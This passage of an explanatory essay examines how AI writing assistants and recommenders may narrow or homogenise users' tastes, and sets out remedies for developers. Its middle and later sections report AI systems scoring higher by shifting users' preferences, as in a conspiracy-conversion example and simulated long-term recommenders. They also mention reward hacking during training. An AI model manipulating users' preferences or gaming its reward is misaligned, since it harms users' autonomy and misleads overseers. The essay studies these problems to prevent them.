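Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through an independent website over about a year. They reasoned that if the loop is real, the variety of people's messages should fall over time, and its trend should turn downward when a new version of the model replaces the old one.

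A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and these were then sorted into a tree that runs from broad themes to narrow topics. Two concepts count as far apart if the smallest branch containing both is large. A set of messages scores 1 if its concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

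Overall, diversity on these value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, it fell for both models. People may have used the two models for different kinds of work, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference on moral and political subjects.

The changes around new versions were more consistent. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three testable version changes. But for one of them, the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, four of the six diversity measures showed no clear change, and one of those four pointed upward.

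The researchers then looked at individuals among the most active 1% of users. They estimated how the diversity of a person's messages changed with each new version, after adjusting for the date, the person's language and other factors. The table converts their estimates to standard deviations of the variation the analysis left unexplained. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if new versions had no effect.

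| Measure of diversity | Change per new version | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Spread across topics, value-laden | −0.14 | 0.035 |
| Difference between conversations, value-laden | −0.14 | 0.030 |
| Main measure, value-laden | −0.12 | 0.070 |
| Main measure, without templated messages | −0.04 | 0.353 |
| Main measure, all messages | −0.04 | 0.495 |
| Depth in the tree, value-laden | 0.00 | 0.983 |

All six estimates are negative, but only two are statistically significant, and the effects are small. They also measure narrowing rather than homogenization, because each one describes the range of a single person's messages. The analysis of everyone's messages together doesn't isolate homogenization either, because the combined messages can become less varied if each person's range narrows or if people become more alike.

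Other explanations are possible. A new version answers differently from the old one, whatever its training data, and people may adjust what they write in response. That would be uptake without any return of users' data. New versions might also attract different people or different uses. Following the same individuals only partly solves this problem, since a heavy user can find new uses. Among less active users, diversity rose with use. Qiu and colleagues suspect that newcomers were discovering what the model could do, and that people who found it less helpful had left.

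The biggest gap is in the fourth link. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations, which reached its models through the API. They argue that this doesn't matter as long as WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general. But the analysis can't show that any new version of the model learned from messages an earlier version had influenced. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as early-stage evidence and suggest that AI companies run randomized experiments on their own chatbots.

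### Whether convergence grows from model to model

If the slow path were strong, each generation of models should leave people more alike than the last. The population-level evidence doesn't establish that this is happening. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports a test of 27 language models on 155 topics, with 200 versions of the prompt for each. Every model gave less varied information than a Google search. Even the output of GPT-5, the most varied model, was at least 18.7% less varied than the search results.

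This comparison shows that models offer a narrow range of information, but a web search is a different baseline from an earlier model. GPT-5 ranked first and was among the newer models tested, which doesn't fit a steady decline, although one model can't establish a trend. The test also measured what models write, not what people write after using them. Sourati and colleagues tracked people's writing, but the trends they found also depend on how many people used the tools.

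None of the studies described so far observed all four links in the same users. Akbulut and colleagues followed people who used a personalized assistant, but only for five days, and they didn't retrain the assistant on those people's behaviour. Qiu and colleagues could see messages from before and after new model versions, but not the training data or what the users would have written alone. OpenAI knew that user ratings had gone into its update, but its account doesn't cover whether ChatGPT had already changed those users' tastes.

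A developer already holds most of the missing records. It can look up what the assistant offered someone, what they did next, whether the conversation went into the training data, and what the next model offered the same person. It doesn't know what the person would have done without the assistant unless it withholds the assistant from some people at random.

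## Deciding which changes to prevent and how to prevent them

A developer who withheld the assistant at random would still have to decide which of the changes it caused were bad. Suppose Ruth's emails, full of digressions and odd jokes, score 10 on the scale used here. After a year with an assistant, they average 3. If she still picks a draft at 10 over one at 3 when neither is labelled, only her expressed preference has changed. The assistant's estimate of her preference is wrong, and it should offer something closer to 10. The decision is harder if she picks the draft at 3 and finds her old emails embarrassing.

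### Which of Ruth's preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats deciding which changes to prevent as a choice about which version of a person should judge an AI system's behavior. It compares eight standards and finds that each either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

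An operator could go by the preferences Ruth had at the start and keep offering her drafts at 10. This removes the most obvious reward for changing her, but it also treats anything she learns as damage, and she may have learned that colleagues never reached the question in her fourth paragraph. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging a man's unhealthy habits of thought because he endorsed them when it learned his preferences. Serving someone's starting preferences can even lead the person away from them. In another example, which they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an assistant serves a man's greatest ambition, to be a poet, by pushing him into a life he then dislikes and keeping him there.

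If the operator goes by Ruth's current preferences, the assistant offers her drafts at 3, which respects her right to change her mind. But a system can then raise its score by changing the user's preferences. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Bob rates conspiracy content at −100 before he believes in it and at 100 afterwards. By the third exposure, the system's total score is higher than if it had not converted him. An assistant that writes ordinary prose better than eccentric prose would likewise get higher ratings from Ruth once she preferred ordinary prose.

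Retraining on fresh feedback may not help, because by then Bob asks for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues see a similar weakness in the usual way of training language models on human ratings, since people rate an answer after it has already influenced them. None of this proves that any assistant has acted on the incentive.

In a well-known fable, a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), calls wants that people adjust to their options in this way adaptive preferences. The fox wouldn't mind if someone took the grapes away, but only because he already believes he can't have them. Elster argues that if people adapted completely, they would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so their satisfaction couldn't guide a decision. An operator who asks Ruth whether she likes her drafts faces a mild form of this problem. Khosrowi and Beck similarly question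 whether recommender systems collect genuine information about the preferences that matter for people's welfare.

A more neutral standard is what Ruth would want now if she had never used the assistant. A control group can estimate this for people like her, though not for her individually. If similar people without the assistant moved from 10 to 8 over the year, the operator would aim for 8. But the other influences on Ruth may have been bad, such as a manager who mocked her jokes. The standard also rules out helping people improve more than they would have anyway, which makes little sense for a tutor. And as Ruth's colleagues adopt assistants, the emails she reads will change whether or not she uses one.

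The remaining candidate is what Ruth would endorse on reflection. The operator could show her some old emails, explain how the assistant's drafts differed from them, let her write unaided for a month, and then ask which style she wants. Elster suggests one way to interpret the result. Nussbaum explains in *Women and Human Development* that he expects changes that come from learning to be hard to reverse, whereas an adaptive preference reverses when the options do. For example, someone might prefer the city while living there, and the country after moving there. If Ruth drifts back to 10 within the month, she had probably just adapted to the drafts. If she keeps writing plainly because people now answer her questions, she has probably learned something.

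Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, focuses on whether the influence was covert. A person who asks an assistant for plainer emails has decided to change, and that can increase their autonomy. They haven't made that decision if their emails became plainer through a process they couldn't see.

Neither test is reliable on its own. A habit Ruth has had for a year can be hard to reverse even if she learned nothing from it. Being open about the influence may not be enough either, since warning people about biased autocomplete didn't reduce its effect on their opinions.

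Nussbaum also objects that giving up an unreachable wish is often healthy. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she doesn't think people should cling to such hopes. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, likewise argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. Nussbaum judges these changes by the importance of what the person stopped wanting. She describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who didn't consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise. Afterwards they demanded clean water, and they wouldn't choose to go back. The programme deliberately changed their preferences, and they were better off for it.

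Jokes in emails matter much less than clean water, so an operator can reasonably leave that choice to Ruth, as long as she is informed. The operator would have more reason to intervene if an assistant were gradually weakening a user's dialect, religious practice or willingness to complain about bad treatment, even if the user seemed content.

### When it helps people to become more alike

Changes that make users more alike can also benefit the people who read their writing. Thejaswi and colleagues point out that shared conventions can make writing clearer and easier to evaluate. If all the nurses in a hospital start writing handover notes in the same order, the next shift finds what it needs faster. An operator who tried to keep users as different as possible could lose such benefits and add to the polarisation that Kirk and colleagues warn about.

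The majority's convenience is a weak reason to neglect rare tastes. When Castro and colleagues modelled an AI biased against unusual preferences, people with common preferences gained only slightly, people with unusual ones lost a lot, and the population as a whole was worse off.

For doubtful cases, Carroll and colleagues propose the cautious rule that a system should act only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no system. The Ruth who wanted 10 and the Ruth who wants 3 would probably both accept an assistant that fixed her spelling and offered a plain version beside her own. But when the versions disagree as sharply as the two Bobs do, the only policy that satisfies the rule may be to do nothing.

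*Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, proposes that AI developers govern how preferences develop instead of treating them as fixed targets, but someone would still have to decide which changes in preferences are good.

### Recording what the assistant showed

Most of the remedies work better if the log records what the assistant showed, what else it could have shown, and how likely each option was. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, use these probabilities, called propensities, to correct for uneven exposure:

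corrected total = sum of (observed outcome / chance of observing it)

For example, an assistant might choose greetings at random, using a plain one 90% of the time and a playful one 10% of the time. Over 100 emails, the user accepts 45 of the 90 plain greetings and 8 of the 10 playful ones. In the raw log, 85% of the accepted greetings are plain. Dividing each count of accepted greetings by the probability of choosing that type gives 45/0.9 = 50 for plain greetings and 8/0.1 = 80 for playful ones, so this user prefers playful greetings.

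Schnabel and colleagues tested the weighting method on a complete set of known film ratings. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, with some scores more likely to appear than others, and compared several sets of predictions. One set had a true average error of 0.026 and another 0.102. Without weighting, the better set seemed to have an error of 0.173 and the worse one 0.011, so a developer would have picked the worse set. With weighting, the average estimates matched the true errors. They also report that weighting made predictions more accurate on real data, and Chaney and colleagues' preliminary test of reweighting was also encouraging.

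Weighting makes the estimates noisier. In the greeting example, one extra acceptance adds 10 to the playful total but only 1.1 to the plain one. *Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) lists this high variance as a drawback, along with the need for accurate propensities. If the team wrongly believed that the assistant showed playful greetings 20% of the time, it would calculate 40 for playful and 56 for plain, and get the user's preference backwards. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes checking propensities in complex settings as an open problem. Checking them is much easier if the system chose at random by a known rule. Weighting also cannot recover a preference for something the assistant never shows.

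Reweighting is harder with language models, because they can write so many different emails that the chance of any particular one is close to zero. A team can reweight a few broad choices, such as a plain or playful tone, but not whole drafts.

This method corrects for which suggestions people saw but not for how those suggestions changed them. To measure the change, the team must sometimes withhold suggestions. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) weights outcomes using the probability that a recommendation was shown or withheld, then takes the difference between the two groups. Suppose the assistant suggests "Best regards" in a random 80% of emails. The user signs off that way in 56 of the 80 emails with the suggestion and 4 of the 20 without it. That is 60 emails out of 100, which looks like a clear preference. The corrected rates are 70% with the suggestion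 and 20% without it, and the 20% is the better guide to the user's own habit.

When people move partway toward a draft, a team that knows the uptake can work backwards:

taste = (behaviour − λ × offer) / (1 − λ)

If λ is 0.5, a user who writes at 7.5 after an offer of 5 has a taste of 10. But a user with the same taste and a λ of 0.3 would write at 8.5, and a formula that assumes 0.5 would put their taste at 12. People probably differ too much in uptake for a team to rely on this formula for individuals.

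### Keeping some data free of influence

A team can reserve a small, random share of requests in which the assistant stays silent or chooses among its options at random. Users get slightly worse help on those requests, but the team learns what people do when the model isn't steering them. It can also use this sample to improve its propensity estimates for the rest of the data. Turning personalization off wouldn't provide the same information, because a generic assistant influences people too.

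Reserving two percent of requests protects the population prior far better than it protects any one person's profile. Two percent of a million requests is 20,000, which is plenty for estimating what users in general want, but for someone who makes 200 requests a year, it is only four.

The team could also fit the population prior only to data from before people used the assistant, such as old emails that new users agreed to share. In the earlier example, influenced training data lowered the estimate for a newcomer at 10 from 5 to 3.8. A prior based on uninfluenced data would keep the estimate at 5 but wouldn't bring it closer to 10.

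A baseline-only prior also wouldn't help the existing user whose estimate fell from 5 to 3.75, because that drop came from the user's own writing, which the model had influenced. Thejaswi and colleagues' comparison showed that freezing a shared model doesn't necessarily keep people further apart either.

A frozen prior also goes out of date. If the true average moves from 0 to 3 for reasons unrelated to the assistant and ρ is 0.5, a typical newcomer at 3 gets 1.5. A newcomer at 10 gets 5 instead of the 6.5 that an up-to-date prior would give. The team could refresh the baseline every year with writing from newcomers, but more and more of them will have used another company's assistant first.

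### Giving more weight to the individual

Raising the personal weight ρ directly reduces the pull toward the average. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, diversity, measured by squared distances between users, is 1/(1 − ρλ)² times as high with personalized models as with a shared model, where λ is the uptake. With an uptake of 0.4, diversity is 1.6 times as high at a personal weight of 0.5 and 2.4 times as high at 0.9.

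More or clearer signals justify a higher weight ρ, but overriding the shrinkage formula to raise ρ without them passes more noise on to users. Suppose again that tastes and noise both have a variance of 25. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the expected squared error for the user at 10 from 31.25 to 21.25, but increases the average across all users from 12.5 to 20.5.

A cap on shrinkage, like the one that improved the prediction for Roberto Clemente, is a gentler option. If the estimate can't be more than 3 units from the user's own signal, a signal of 10 gives an estimate of 7 instead of 5. A signal of 4 still gives an estimate of 2, so people with common tastes keep the benefit of shrinkage.

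Relying more on someone's history can also narrow their choices, as it did for some of the personalized agents that Matz and colleagues tested. A team that gives personal history more weight should therefore track how varied each user's choices are, as well as how much users differ from one another.

*UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a way to personalize a language model using the corrections a user makes during conversations. The method converts these corrections into shifts in the model's internal activity, averages them across sessions, and adds the result whenever the model answers that user. A strength setting controls how much it adds. The shared model doesn't change, so one user's corrections can't affect anyone else's assistant.

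Corrections from unusual users are useful because they show where the default went wrong. But a user who has grown used to ordinary drafts may stop correcting them. The method is designed to match the preferences people reveal, so it could reproduce a preference that an assistant created.

### Offering choices and making tastes easier to explain

If the assistant estimates a user's taste at 5, it can offer drafts at 2, 5 and 8 instead of only one at 5. The user at 10 picks the 8 and, with an uptake of 0.5, writes at 9 rather than 7.5. The choice also indicates which direction to try next, so the next set could be 5, 8 and 11.

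Showing several drafts gives the user more to read, and it only helps if the drafts really differ. Three attempts by the same model might be close together, at 4.5, 5 and 5.5 for example. The assistant should also keep including an unusual option after users have ignored it for a while, so that it doesn't disappear for good. Consulting several AIs won't necessarily add variety, since they may agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) examines the pressure to conform when people receive advice from more than one AI.

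Castro and colleagues would prefer to make it easier for users to communicate with the AI, so that unusual users find it worthwhile to explain themselves. An assistant could draft the explanation. *UPSHIFT* mentions two earlier methods, PRELUDE and CIPHER, which infer a written description of someone's preferences from their edits and include it in later prompts. If a product displayed that description, Ruth could change "prefers brief, formal emails" to "likes jokes, except with clients" in a few seconds.

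A better description of the user may not improve the model's guesses much, though. In one test in *P-GenRM*, a language model with basic instructions predicted people's choices correctly 62.4% of the time. Developing a description of the user first raised this to 64.0%, and giving the model users' stated criteria raised it to 63.6%. These averages don't rule out a larger gain for unusual users.

Kirk and colleagues note that people from minority groups may need a technology to adapt more to them, and so may have to do more of the work of adapting it. A team can check for this by counting how many corrections users make before they accept a draft, and comparing the counts for users at different distances from the average.

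### Letting users set the controls

A single "personalization" slider would control both how closely an assistant follows a user's history and how often it tries something different, but users may want to set these separately. For example, someone might want an assistant that knows their style very well but occasionally departs from it. How closely the assistant follows their history mainly affects the pull toward the average, while trying something different can counteract narrowing.

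Random exploration is inefficient for unusual users. If one draft in ten moves 5 units in a random direction from an estimate of 5, the user at 10 sees their own style in only one draft in 20 on average. Letting users say which direction they want would help. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) applies this idea to choosing among several language models. It combines comparisons between models with the user's written feedback, which adds a bonus to some models' scores. If two models otherwise tie, a bonus of 1 raises the predicted chance of preferring the favoured one from 50% to 76%. The method limits the bonus so that it can't outweigh the comparisons.

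Controls also make influence more open, which is what matters on Colburn's account. But they depend on users noticing a change, and the people who have adapted most may be the least likely to notice. Most users may also never open the settings, so the developer's defaults would still determine what happens to them.

Users can also disagree with their own earlier instructions. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Ruth might save the instruction "keep my jokes" and delete it a year later. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to remind her why she saved it and then do what she asks now. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) examines the extra work that people with such conflicting preferences must do to steer an algorithm.

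### Penalizing predicted changes in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to make a recommender avoid changing people. They train a prediction model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to estimate how users' tastes would develop under a new recommender. The new recommender earns points for choices that suit the user's current preferences, and more points if those choices would also suit the user's starting preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which stand in for natural change.

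They tested this on simulated users, whose preferences they could observe directly. The table gives the recommenders' average scores when trained on those users. A short-term recommender considers only the next choice, while a long-term one plans ahead.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
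| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender shifted users' preferences toward ones it could satisfy more easily, and users would have disliked the result by their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also lowered the score on current preferences by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company would notice it. The penalized recommender's top total score is also less impressive than it looks, because the recommender was trained to maximize that total.

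A real developer couldn't observe users' preferences and would have to rely on the prediction model. When Carroll and colleagues trained and scored the long-term recommenders using that model, the penalized one still scored better. However, the model estimated the unpenalized recommender's total at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. A developer could therefore choose the better system and still underestimate how much harm the other one would do.

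The simulation also rewarded steering by design, and real users' tastes change in more complicated ways than those of simulated users. The standard of natural change is even harder to apply to an assistant, because receiving emails in random styles isn't much like having no assistant. The penalty discourages every shift outside the approved ones, including changes that users would welcome.

Researchers have tested a related method in language models that penalizes what the model writes instead of how users change. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model periodically examines answers produced during training, looks for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes penalties for them. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative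 writing, this suppressed patterns that otherwise spread to most responses, and it allowed longer training before quality declined. A similar check might stop a stock phrase from becoming standard for everyone, but it wouldn't detect users who had already started to use the phrase themselves.

### Where a team with limited means should start

Some steps take little effort now but can't be done later. Before launch, the team should collect samples of users' unaided writing, with their permission. The team should also log what the assistant offers and how likely it was to offer each broad option. Text from the assistant should be labeled so that neither the memory system nor the next round of training treats it as the user's own.

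The next step is to find the strongest link in the feedback loop. Comparing the assistant's drafts with what unusual users wrote before launch shows how far the drafts are from those users' own writing. Randomly varying the drafts shows how much users adopt from them. The memory test described earlier shows whether the assistant later treats accepted suggestions as the user's own preferences.

With those figures, the team can use the earlier formulas to compare remedies before building any. The table shows where the behaviour of the user at 10 would settle, starting from a personal weight of 0.5.

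| Change | If uptake is 0.4 | If uptake is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Learn only from uninfluenced work | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| Raise the personal weight to 0.8 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Halve the uptake | 8.9 | 7.1 |

At an uptake of 0.4, cleaning the training data recovers only half a unit. The team would do better to improve the drafts by asking for clearer signals, offering varied candidates and capping the shrinkage. At an uptake of 0.9, removing influenced data recovers twice as much as raising the personal weight, and reducing uptake recovers the most. To reduce uptake, the assistant could wait until the user has written a few sentences, or make suggestions only on request. Users would probably save less time with either change, and the team should measure uptake again to see whether it worked.

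If the feedback comes mainly through memory, the team can exclude assistant-written text from each user's profile without retraining anything. If it comes through a shared prior that the team controls, a baseline-only prior or a reserved share of uninfluenced data is the better choice. A team that builds on another company's model can't change how that company trains the model, but can control its own memory system and the drafts it offers users.

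A small team can wait to use full reweighting until its logs contain enough random variation to support it, and should probably leave penalties on predicted shifts to researchers. After each change, the team should again measure the distance between users and the range of each user's choices. If users have become more distinct but each user's range has shrunk, the team should add some exploration before raising the personal weight further.
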